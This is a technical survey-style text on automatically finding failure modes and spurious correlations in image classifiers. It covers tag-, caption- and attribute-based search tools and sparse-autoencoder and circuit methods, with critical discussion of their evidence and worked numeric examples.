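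PRIME also recovered the planted failure modes of Waterbirds. The classifier recognised 33.00% of waterbirds but only 10.47% of those with the tag "wood", and 87.41% of landbirds but only 62.50% of those with "black" and "sea". Neither drop reaches the 30-point threshold that Rezaei and colleagues report using, perhaps because they measured these accuracies on different images from the ones they searched. A fixed threshold also works badly for a class with low accuracy, because when the class average is 33%, only groups with an accuracy of 3% or less can qualify.

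PRIME looks for tags whose presence lowers accuracy, so it can miss failures caused by the absence of something, such as a chest drain. It would find that failure only if another tag happened to correlate with the drain's absence.

### Whether nearby images share attributes

Rezaei and colleagues justify naming attributes first by testing CLIP's embedding space. They used CelebA, which has celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes, and CUB-200, which has bird photographs labelled with 312. If distance in that space reflected shared attributes, two images with attributes in common should lie closer together than a random pair.

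Sharing attributes had a weak effect on how close a pair was. On CelebA, a pair with at least one shared attribute had a 49% chance of being farther apart than a random pair, where 50% would mean that sharing an attribute makes no difference. The chance was 42% with at least three shared attributes, 34% with five and 25% with seven. On CUB-200, it was 30% for pairs with at least 15 shared attributes and 12% for pairs with at least 24.

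The figures for a few shared attributes matter most here because PRIME's failure modes have one to four tags. Images that share only the relevant attribute may be scattered across the embedding space. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that blond men vary more in CLIP's space than blond people in general.

However, the averages may hide large differences between attributes. Gender could affect CLIP's distances much more than earrings do, and clustering would then work for only some failure modes.

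Another test took random images and the 50 nearest neighbours of each. On average, only 2.9 of the CelebA attributes and 1.5 of the CUB-200 attributes appeared in at least 80% of the neighbours. Rezaei and colleagues compare this with the largest number of attributes that an image shares with any 50 others, which averaged 7.6 for CelebA and 12.3 for CUB-200. This comparison is less informative, because images chosen for their shared attributes will have more of them in common than nearest neighbours do in almost any embedding.

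### How well the descriptions fit

Rezaei and colleagues also scored the descriptions automatically, using the similarity between a description and an image in CLIP's space. They report three scores:

- Similarity is the average over the images in the failure mode, and higher is better.
- Coherency is the standard deviation of those similarities, and lower is better, since a good description should fit all the images about equally.
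- Specificity is an AUC, the probability that the description fits a random image in the failure mode better than a random image of the same class outside it.

PRIME beat Domino on all three scores across several datasets. Some of Domino's phrases on Living17 were clearly wrong, such as "the titanic sinking" and "oil shale" for foxes.

The similarity score favours PRIME, though, because its descriptions contain the class name, as in "a photo of ape black branch", which should raise the similarity to any picture of an ape. Domino chooses phrases that leave out what images of the class have in common. Specificity is a fairer comparison because the images outside the failure mode belong to the same class. But PRIME also uses the tags in the description to select the images, so the description is likely to fit them. None of the scores involves the classifier, so an accurate description of a false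 alarm could score as well as one of a real failure mode.

The PRIME paper compared its method with Jain and colleagues' only on Living17 and CelebA, because theirs needs a hand-written list of phrases for each dataset. On CelebA, where that list was very detailed, their descriptions scored slightly better than PRIME's. A good phrase list can apparently make up for the usual order of finding failures first and describing them afterward.

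### Keywords from captions

A tagging model can supply only the tags it knows. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the words from free-form captions instead. Their tool, Bias-to-Text, starts from the errors but puts them into words before looking for what they share. A captioning model describes every misclassified image of a class, and a keyword extractor picks out the words that recur. Many of these words, such as "bird", simply describe the class. To filter them out, the tool gives each keyword *a* the score

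s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct),

where D_wrong and D_correct are the images of the class that the classifier gets wrong and right, and sim is the average similarity between the word and those images in CLIP's space. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09.

This approach can find words that nobody would have put on a list. In a collection of household photographs from richer and poorer countries, the keywords included "cave" for misclassified wardrobes and "fire" for misclassified stoves. Kim and colleagues also found the keyword "bee" for photographs labelled "fly". The pictures showed bees, so the labels were wrong.

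Kim and colleagues support their score with a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. But they measured that accuracy as an AUC, which is how well an image's similarity to the keyword predicts that the classifier gets it right. The score and the AUC both come from comparing the same similarities between the same correctly and incorrectly classified images, so they would correlate strongly even if CLIP could not recognize what a keyword describes, such as bamboo.

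Bias-to-Text also considers one keyword at a time. In the ape example, each tag alone lowers accuracy by 13 to 17 points, but the three together lower it by 45. Testing single words would therefore reveal only the smaller drops.

### HiBug and HiBug2

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) uses a language model to choose which attributes to test. The user describes the task, and ChatGPT proposes attributes, such as gender, age and hair colour for a classifier that detects lipstick. BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, collects possible values for each attribute from a sample of images and then assigns a value to every image. HiBug calculates the classifier's accuracy for each value and for combinations of values. It also suggests why a group fails, labelling it a rare case if it seldom occurs in the training set and reporting a spurious correlation if the classifier's predictions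 follow the attribute closely enough.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on the benchmark that accompanied Domino. HiBug named the right feature or a synonym for 72.6% of 457 planted correlations with a strength above 0.7, and for 66.6% of 99 planted rare subgroups. Domino found the right words about 40% of the time, but the comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues left out the weaker correlations and 19 of the rare subgroups.

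HiBug can combine all its attributes at once, which makes the groups very small. In one run, it spread 20,000 images over 4,536 combinations, an average of about four each, far below PRIME's minimum of 30. The group descriptions also include every attribute, whether or not it matters to the failure.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) improved HiBug's attributes and search. The original attributes mostly described the main object, and their values could overlap, such as "young", "teens" and "12" for age. HiBug2 uses a GPT model with image input to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as its sharpness. The model also compares pairs of images to find differences, and suggests features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. Some attributes have the values "yes" and "no", so HiBug2 can find failures that involve something absent, such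 as a teddy bear that isn't holding anything.

HiBug2 searches by adding one attribute at a time. An extra attribute can raise or lower accuracy, but it can never increase the number of matching images, so HiBug2 can drop any combination with fewer than ten images along with every longer combination that contains it. It builds a combination of three attributes only by merging two surviving pairs that share an attribute. For combinations of four, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination against the data. HiBug2 then removes any combination with higher accuracy than a shorter one it contains, which is like PRIME's third condition with a margin of zero. *FailureAtlas* (2025) applies a similar tree search to image generators.

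Assigning the attributes takes over 95% of the running time, or about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 queries in parallel. This happens only once per dataset, so later versions of a model take seconds to check.

Chen and colleagues searched for combinations of three attributes where a model's performance was at least 0.2 below its overall level. They also measured how much the worst 10% of combinations overlapped between models.

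| Task | Models | Failing combinations per model | Overlap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying five kinds of bear | 3 | 384 to 1,086 | 31% |
| Estimating people's poses | 4 | 2,053 to 11,357 | 73% |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 4 | 2,014 to 4,808 | 86% |

They infer that detectors fail mainly because some objects, such as partly hidden ones, are inherently hard to detect, whereas classifiers fail more because of their training data.

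The 1,086 failure modes listed for the weakest classifier are too many for a person to read, and most can't be separate problems. Each is a combination of attributes covering at least ten images, so without overlap they would need at least 10,860 images. The bear test used only 4,250, or 850 per class.

Chen and colleagues checked this by training the classifier further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that combination and from 84.0% to 86.2% on failing combinations that shared one of the two attributes, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated ones. They conclude that the combinations are not distinct bugs.

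HiBug2 helped somewhat with repair. Adding 500 training images that matched the worst combinations raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for random images and 83.2% for images selected with the original HiBug. HiBug2's better attributes therefore added less than one point over the original HiBug in this test.

HiBug2 also tries to predict failures that don't appear in the held-out images. It either replaces one attribute value in a known failing combination with a similar value or uses GPT to suggest difficult cases. Performance on the predicted groups was 7.6% to 64.6% below the overall level, depending on the task and method.

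### Sentences instead of tags

Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" can't express how things relate, for example that a person is hiding part of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* therefore has a language model write sentences about possible failures, some from general knowledge and some from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then judges how well each sentence fits each object.

On a benchmark with 21 failure modes of object detectors that researchers had described in advance, HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations, and 36% were related to a known failure mode. GH-ESD returned 102 sentences, and 74% were related. GH-ESD also covered 90% of the known failure modes, compared with 71% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which results were related, and GH-ESD had used the same model to generate its sentences. The researchers had also written the known failure modes as sentences, which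 may have helped GH-ESD further.

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, define the task for a fixed list of sentences 𝒮, such as "an image taken at night". The correct answer is the set

S*_β = { s ∈ 𝒮 : ω(s) < ω_avg − β },

where ω(s) is the model's average performance on the images that sentence *s* fits, ω_avg is its average on all images, and β is a margin that the user chooses. With labels, one could simply measure the performance for each sentence, much as PRIME does for tags. Csurka and colleagues try to recover the set without labels. They treat images on which the model is unsure as hard and the rest as easy, cluster both kinds in an embedding space like CLIP's, and look for sentences that fit a hard cluster better than the nearest easy one.

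This brings back some of the problems of clustering. One test used a model that outlines objects in street scenes and was trained on daytime pictures in clear weather. On pictures taken in bad weather and at night, the method often chose sentences about fog and rain. These fit the clusters, but the model didn't perform badly enough in fog and rain for them to count as failures. The method missed "taken at night", a real failure, because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. When Csurka and colleagues split the images by true performance instead of confidence, the method found night but still returned fog and rain.

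They also compared lists of sentences on another set of street scenes. One list had 148 sentences written by hand, and another had 1,016 generated by a language model. The longer list did worse at recovering the full set of failures. It contained many near-synonyms, such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night", and the method kept only three sentences per cluster. A third list, based on the dataset's own records, mostly named objects and did not describe the hard clusters in enough detail.

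Even a long vocabulary limits what a tool can find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HiBug may miss a failure if its models overlook the relevant attribute, and they let users add attributes by hand. Kim and colleagues expect captions to be less informative for medical and satellite images, where unknown failures may matter most.

### Wrong words and misleading words

Readable descriptions can also be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 butterfly photographs and 55 tags. About 87% of the tags it assigned were right, and it found about 82% of the tags that applied. If its omissions were independent, about 55% of the images to which three particular tags applied would receive all three.

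HiBug2 accepts groups of ten images. Two wrongly tagged images can change the accuracy of such a group by up to 20 points, which is the entire margin that defines a failure. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong values hardly change a group's average performance, but this is true only for large groups.

Captioning errors are more misleading when they resemble the classifier's own. The highest-scoring keyword that Kim and colleagues list for misclassified landbirds is "seagull", with a score of 3.10. Gulls are waterbirds in this dataset, so these pictures can't show gulls. The keyword correctly suggests water in the background, but the captioning model probably relied on that water to identify the bird, as the classifier did.

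A tag may describe a picture correctly without being what the classifier responds to. Rezaei and colleagues warn that a tag such as "white" may refer to something in the background instead of the animal. Accuracy on foxes was 35.29% in zoo pictures that contained something white, but the white object could be another animal or a wall. HiBug2 found that BLIP tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contains something man-made, such as a zoo fence. The fence may be the cause, or it may accompany other features of zoo photographs, and accuracy figures can't separate attributes that usually occur together.

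*CUBIC* (2025) examines the classifier's decision without needing any misclassified images. It measures how the presence of a concept shifts the embedding of a general label, such as "bird", and whether the shift is in the direction that changes the classifier's decision. It works only for linear classifiers on top of a vision-language model's embeddings. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language model to propose several explanations for a classifier's behaviour and write code to test each one on images. It reports an explanation only after several experiments support it.

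## Finding failure causes in the model's own features

When several attributes occur together, accuracy figures can't show which of them a classifier responds to. Some researchers therefore identify the learned features that push the classifier towards an answer, then pick out the ones that don't belong to the class, such as water for a waterbird.

### Heatmaps and decision trees

SpRAy, an early method, finds recurring patterns in heatmaps that score each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the heatmaps of many images to a low resolution and clustered them. One pattern showed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag printed on the photographs. A person still has to inspect SpRAy's clusters to find such shortcuts (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*).

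Achara and colleagues automate that step for an attribute the user already suspects, such as the background. They train two more networks on balanced data, one to predict the same label as the classifier and one to predict the attribute. They subtract whatever the first network's heatmap explains from the heatmaps of the classifier and the attribute network. If the two remainders are similar, the classifier is probably using the attribute. They then sort the heatmaps into eight recurring patterns. For one pattern on celebrity portraits, the classifier got nine of the ten most typical images wrong, and most of the ten showed blond men.

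This requires labels for the attribute, which a developer searching for an unknown failure doesn't have. A heatmap also locates the evidence without identifying it. On Waterbirds, the shortcut patterns were diffuse, and a bright area beside a duck could be bamboo, shade or a tree's straight edge.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla et al., 2021) introduces Barlow, which works with features instead of pixels. The features come from a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because such networks tend to learn features that match things people can see. Barlow then fits a small decision tree that predicts from a few features whether the classifier is wrong. On Waterbirds, one branch might collect the waterbirds with a low "water" feature, many of which the classifier gets wrong. A person names each feature by looking at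 the images that activate it most.

Barlow depends on single features having a clear meaning, but in ordinary networks they often don't. One feature may respond to both water and forest, because the network has more concepts to represent than features. The sparse autoencoder is the most popular attempt to separate the concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most recent work in this area studies vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small square patches and keep a list of numbers, called an activation, for each patch. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information between patches, and another step transforms each patch separately. A sparse autoencoder takes the activation x of one patch at one layer and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous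 Interpretation of Vision Models*, define it as follows:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, gives every dictionary feature a score and replaces negative scores with 0. The resulting list f(x) is much longer than x, often 16 or 32 times as long. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its score. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec are what training adjusts, so as to minimise

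‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total score, so the autoencoder does better if it explains each activation with few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Training uses no labels or predefined features. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* highest scores.

Here is a small example of the TopK kind, with *k* = 1 and all offsets set to 0. Activations have two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with the directions

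- water: (1, 0)
- duck bill: (0, 1)
- forest: (0.6, −0.8).

A patch has the activation (1.3, −1.6). If the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 1.3 for water, −1.6 for duck bill, and 1.3 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.06 for forest. The autoencoder keeps the forest score and sets the others to 0. The reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.236, −1.648), which leaves an error of (0.064, 0.048).

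Another patch has the activation (1.3, 0.1). Its scores are 1.3 for water, 0.1 for duck bill and 0.70 for forest, so the autoencoder keeps water. The first number is 1.3 in both patches, so someone who studied only that number would find that it responds to both water and forest, which the dictionary separates.

Real dictionaries have thousands of unnamed features. To name one, researchers collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share, or have a vision-language model describe them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested whether the features are easier to interpret than the network's own numbers. Sixteen people without a background in the field judged random samples of both without knowing which was which, and found the features more interpretable at every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as the gap between two objects,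 were the hardest to interpret.

### Switching a feature off

The images that activate a feature show what it correlates with. To learn whether the classifier uses the feature, researchers change it and watch the output. Removing the feature entirely is called ablation. Stevens and colleagues give a careful method for these tests. They encode the activation with the autoencoder, reconstruct it and store the reconstruction error. Then they change the feature's score, reconstruct the activation again and add the stored error back. They run the rest of the network on the result and compare the new output with the original. Without the stored error, the output could change simply because the autoencoder is imperfect.

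Suppose the classifier in the example predicts "landbird" when −x₁ − 3x₂ is positive, and the first patch comes from a duck in a forest. The activation (1.3, −1.6) gives 3.5, so the classifier wrongly predicts "landbird". Setting the forest feature to 0 leaves only the stored error (0.064, 0.048), which gives −0.21 and changes the prediction to "waterbird". The forest feature contributed 3.71 points to the score.

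Setting a feature to 0 can produce an activation unlike that of any real image, so some researchers set it to its average or median value across many images instead. The test then compares the image with a typical one.

### ConceptScope

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find skewed attributes in a labelled dataset. For example, in ImageNet, a photo dataset with a thousand classes, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle pictures show a beach and only 15% are underwater.

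They train the autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and average each feature over all of an image's patches. For each class, they sort the features into three types. "Target" concepts are essential to the class, such as a turtle's shell. "Context" concepts are everything else, and "bias" concepts are the context concepts that are unusually common in that class, such as sand.

To separate target from context, they mask the part of the image where a feature is active and measure how much CLIP's match with the class name drops. They also keep only that part and measure how much of the match remains:

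N = average of P(y | x) / P(y | x without the concept)

S = average of P(y | only the concept) / P(y | x)

P is the similarity in CLIP's space between the image and the class name. Suppose P is 0.30 for a photograph and "sea turtle". If masking the shell lowers P to 0.24, the shell's ratio N is 1.25. If masking the sand lowers P only to 0.29, the sand's ratio is 1.03. A feature is a target concept if the mean of its N and S is far enough above the average for the class. Choi and Lim call any remaining feature a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

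They tested this on datasets with planted correlations. For each class, they took the bias concepts of the other classes and retrieved the ten test images that activated each one most. On Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits, all the retrieved images had the planted attribute, as did those retrieved by FACTS. NICO++, which has objects in several kinds of surroundings, was harder. Precision at 10 was 73% to 74%, compared with 55% to 61% for FACTS and 24% for Domino.

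The comparison somewhat favours ConceptScope, because its search doesn't use the classifier's errors. It only has to recognise an attribute such as snow, which CLIP does well, while Domino has to find the attribute from a particular classifier's mistakes. ConceptScope's bias concepts describe shortcuts in the dataset, which a given classifier may not have learned.

Choi and Lim argue that searching the training data can reveal a skew that searching the test errors would miss. If the test set has the same skew, it may contain no waterbirds on land, so there would be no errors on such images to find.

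They also used the concepts to test real classifiers. They split each class's ImageNet validation images into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the training average, and measured the accuracy of 34 trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. So for these networks, a faint object lowered accuracy more than an unusual background did.

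### Which features drive a prediction

ConceptScope infers what matters from CLIP's response to masked pictures. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measure how much each feature contributes to CLIP's own predictions. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect of removal by

Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of feature *j* and ∂y/∂aⱼ is how fast the output *y* changes as aⱼ changes. In the example above, the landbird score rises by 1.8 for each unit of the forest feature, and 2.06 × 1.8 gives the same 3.71 points. The estimate is exact there because the score is a plain weighted sum. In a real network, it is an approximation.

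One method flags features that contribute a lot to a prediction but whose images don't match the label. It also flags features whose contribution on a new image is more than three standard deviations above their usual level. Across several versions of CLIP, it found hundreds of unexpected features. Some came from words with two meanings, others from writing in the picture or quirks of the dataset. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings were more prone to dataset-specific correlations than classification by matching images to text. A classifier for skin lesions relied on the background, and correcting that made it more robust.

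An unexpected feature isn't necessarily harmful, however. The method needs a list of expected meanings, and a legitimate feature will also stand out if the list describes it badly.

### Gradient probes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) separate shortcuts from real evidence by studying what changes would correct the classifier's mistakes. Their method needs the trained classifier and held-out images with class labels, but no background labels.

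They use non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few parts in amounts that can't be negative, and each part plays the same role as a dictionary feature. For each class, they cut the images that the classifier assigns to that class into patches and learn a small set of parts from them, ten for Waterbirds.

A waterbird that the classifier misses should still have a waterbird's bill and feet, so the missing evidence is more likely to be water. A landbird that the classifier mistakes for a waterbird lacks those features, so the misleading evidence is also likely to be water. Correcting the first mistake should therefore involve adding water, and correcting the second should involve removing it.

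For every mistake, Vitry and colleagues leave the network alone and move the activation *a* one step in the direction that reduces the loss:

a′ = a − d · ∇L(a).

Here ∇L(a) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *d* is the size of the step. They break both *a* and *a′* into parts and record which parts the step switched on or off. The score of part *k* for class *y* is

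S = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is the share of the class's missed images in which the step switches the part on, minus the share in which it switches the part off. E_FP is the share of false alarms in which the step switches the part off, minus the share in which it switches the part on. Suppose the part is water and the class has 40 missed images and 20 false alarms. If the step switches water on in 30 of the missed images and off in none, E_FN is 0.75. If it switches water off in 14 of the false alarms and on in none, E_FP is 0.70, and the score is 0.725.

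On Waterbirds, the parts with a score above 0.55 were mostly background, which on average filled more than 80% of the patches that activated them most. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold after seeing this result, so the celebrity portraits, where they reused it unchanged, are a fairer test. There, the flagged parts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, against 0.12 for other parts), and one that they examined seemed to respond to the shape and length of the hair. They suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method that works on patches finds only traces of it.

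They then removed the flagged parts from every activation without retraining the network. On the portraits, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points. So the flagged parts affected the classifier's predictions, even though they only partly matched the attribute people had labelled.

The method needs many mistakes to average over. An accurate classifier may make only a handful for each class, so Vitry and colleagues suggest finding more with deliberately difficult images. The method also assumes that the object is clearly visible. If a duck is half hidden by reeds, correcting the mistake might add the bill, and the bill would get a high score.

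### Concept circuits

A classifier may build its answer over many layers, with a graffiti feature in one layer feeding a "freight car" feature in the next. Researchers call a map of such links a circuit. Its nodes are features, and each link shows how strongly one feature influences another.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, build circuits that describe the network in general instead of its response to one picture. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features are also sparse, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the network's patch-by-patch steps, and a feature in one layer can contribute to every later layer. The link from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

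w(s→t) = (sum of what s writes to the layers in between) · (what t responds to),

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Some links are strong only because of chance overlaps between features that never occur together. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply each link by how often both features are active at once.

To check the links, they took 50 random ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most strongly linked features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, but only to 48% when they chose the features by the unadjusted links. Removing random features raised it to 66%, so differences of a few points in this test mean little.

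One method for finding shortcuts starts from the feature that most influences a class, then looks for features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active in pictures of that class. The pictures come from three datasets, to reduce the effect of any one dataset's quirks. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had reported.

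They present only those two classes and don't count false alarms across the others. False alarms seem likely, because a feature for a part of the object that few photographs show, such as the underside of a freight car, could also have a strong link and rarely be active. A person would still have to look at each flagged feature.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds a circuit for one image at a time. It trains a TopK autoencoder on each layer and estimates the strength of each link between two features by how much changing the earlier one would change the class score through the later one. Starting from the last layer, it keeps the few most important features, then the few features in the previous layer that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

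The study tested the method on seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features. For each class, the researchers chose one image that contained the spurious feature, kept three features per layer and interpreted the circuit themselves. They found the spurious feature in all seven classes. For freight cars, the class feature drew on graffiti, containers and wheels in the layer below.

They then set each class's spurious feature to a neutral value and measured how well the network could distinguish pictures of the class from pictures that contained only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a train. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917, so removing one feature found in a single image achieved about four fifths of its gain.

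This is strong evidence that the graffiti feature matters, but weaker evidence that the method would have found it unaided. The researchers already knew which classes had a problem, picked an image that showed it and knew what to look for. They didn't report how often a circuit for an ordinary class contains a feature that looks spurious but does no harm.

Chen, Li and Peng also removed features, in a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP for Waterbirds. The table compares their result with those of Vitry and colleagues. The networks differ, so the rows show only whether each method beat random removal.

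| Test | Group | Before | Flagged features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitry and colleagues, Waterbirds | Worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Vitry and colleagues, celebrity portraits | Worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Chen, Li and Peng, Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 48% | 71% | 22% |

The result in the last row isn't a test of discovery, because the method needs background labels that a developer usually lacks. Chen, Li and Peng used them to compare the circuits for training images with water and with land behind the bird, then removed the features that appeared in only one circuit. Vitry and colleagues didn't use background labels, so their smaller gain is more relevant to an unknown failure.

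### FailSAE

The dictionaries described so far learn only to reconstruct activations. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains a dictionary to predict failures as well. Given an image, the system predicts whether CLIP will classify it correctly and, if not, whether the failure will be an ordinary mistake, a mistake on an image with noise, blur or similar corruption, or a mistake caused by a deliberate attack on the image.

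They train it in three stages:

1. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features.
2. They freeze it and train a small network to predict the kind of failure from the 300 most active features of each image.
3. They train both together, so that the dictionary changes to make failures easier to predict.

The AUC for telling correct from wrong predictions on ImageNet was 81.4%, compared with 77.6% for the best rival, a network called SuperMentor that uses no dictionary. Without the third stage, which trains on failures, the AUC was 70.2%, lower than SuperMentor's. Replacing the ordinary dictionary with CLIP's activations lowered it further, to 64.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on failures.

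Ma and colleagues also report that the training made the features easier to understand. They ranked each dictionary's features by average activation and judged whether the top 1%, about 490 features, were meaningful. They found 217 meaningful features in the failure-trained dictionary and 117 in a standard one. Among the top 5%, the counts were 627 and 457.

These counts are weak evidence that the features explain failures. For each feature, the raters judged whether the ten images that activated it most shared a concept consistent with one class, such as "acoustic guitar" or "pool table". They didn't judge whether the feature had anything to do with CLIP's mistakes. Ma and colleagues don't report who the raters were, how many there were or whether they knew which dictionary a feature came from.

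The criterion also penalizes the features that matter most for finding shortcuts. Forest appears behind many kinds of animal, so the images that activate a forest feature most are likely to come from several classes. The raters could then reject the feature, although a developer would need to find it on Waterbirds. Ma and colleagues' other measure has the same problem, because it counts a feature as better if its ten images come from fewer classes. By this measure, the average feature went from the equivalent of about six equally common classes to about four.

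The counts do show that the dictionary became more tied to the classes. That fits the other main finding, that among the 1,000 most frequently active features, 703 were tied to particular classes for correct predictions but only 586 for ordinary mistakes. The rest were vague or related to style. CLIP makes more mistakes when its features contain little evidence of the class, so a lack of evidence can be used to warn of a likely error. To identify a failure mode, a developer also has to know what kind of picture lacks that evidence.

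Two of the three failure types were also artificial. Ma and colleagues produced them by altering images, so part of the task was to recognise the alteration.

### Features that fire in the wrong place

Most of these methods assume that a feature describes the patches where it is active. But attention mixes information across the whole picture, so a feature can be active on a patch because of something elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives the example of a feature labelled "despair", which was most active on a patch of bare floor because of pills spilled in another part of the picture.

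The CaFE method traces a feature's activation back through the network and scores each patch of the image by how much it contributed. The researchers tested the scores by adding patches of the original image to a blank one, in order of importance, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster in CaFE's order than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active.

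They also inspected 100 features in each layer of CLIP by hand. Few features before the ninth layer were active in the wrong place, but the share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These features tended to represent abstract or composite ideas, such as "knight in armour".

This could affect ConceptScope, which masks the patches where a feature is active to decide whether it belongs to the class. If the cause lies elsewhere, the mask covers the wrong part of the picture. Choi and Lim found that ConceptScope's masks matched hand-drawn outlines of objects better than those of two vision-language models, but the masks scored only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Ablation avoids the location problem because it changes the feature itself wherever it is active. It doesn't help with naming, though, and a person who looked only at the floor would name the "despair" feature wrongly.

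Wrong names are hard to detect automatically. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) developed a test in which a language model names a feature after reading captions of patches from five images, along with how active the feature was on each. The model then uses that name to predict how active the feature will be on patches of other images. A user survey supported the test score as a measure of how clear a feature is to people. The usual measures of a dictionary's quality, such as how well it reconstructs activations, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so a dictionary can do well on them and still have features that people can't interpret. Concept bottleneck models avoid the naming problem by predicting the label from concepts that already have names.

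### Whether the dictionary is needed

Features may also not carry over to new kinds of data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autoencoder's features depend on the data it was trained on. In the paper's example, researchers found a language model feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A failure search needs features that carry over, because failures often appear on pictures unlike the training data.

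The evidence for images is more encouraging but limited. Choi and Lim trained their autoencoder on ImageNet and tested whether it had a feature for each labelled attribute in six other datasets. Its average F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for captions from a vision-language model. The autoencoder scored highest on objects (0.83) and lowest on facial expressions (0.55). But they used labelled images to choose the best feature and threshold for each attribute. So a suitable feature often exists, but a developer without labels would still have to find it among thousands.

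The most direct challenge comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on language models. They trained classifiers on the models' activations in four difficult settings, including one where the test data differed from the training data. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

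They also tried to use the features to find spurious correlations and wrong labels. This looked promising until they found that linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, gave similar results.

There are signs, though not proof, that the same holds for images. Chen, Li and Peng removed background features from CLIP on Waterbirds. With ordinary autoencoders, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose only from 48% to between 53% and 56%. It reached 60% with SpLiCE, which describes CLIP's embeddings with a list of ready-made words and lets a person delete the ones about land. For failure prediction, the linear separators of Jain and colleagues would be a natural simple baseline for FailSAE, since they also learn where CLIP's space contains errors, but Ma and colleagues didn't include them in the comparison.

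The dictionary's main advantage is that it can suggest attributes nobody has thought of. The residual replacement circuit for freight cars contained a graffiti feature without needing pictures labelled for graffiti, as a linear probe would. How useful this is depends on how many harmless features a person has to look through to find such an attribute.

### From reliance to failure

Ablation can show that a classifier relies on a feature, but reliance alone doesn't make the feature a failure mode. Relying on a spurious feature helps as long as its correlation with the label holds, as it does for 95% of the training birds in Waterbirds. The feature causes errors only where the correlation breaks, and only if it is strong enough to outweigh the rest of the evidence.

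Suppose a classifier scores the right answer by adding evidence from the bird and the background, and it is correct when the total is positive. The usual background adds 3 points and an unusual one subtracts 3. If the bird adds 5 points, the totals are 8 and 2, so the classifier is right on both backgrounds. If the bird adds only 2 points, the totals are 5 and −1, so it misclassifies every bird on the unusual background. Removing the background feature would change the score by 3 points in both cases, so the size of that change doesn't show whether the feature causes errors.

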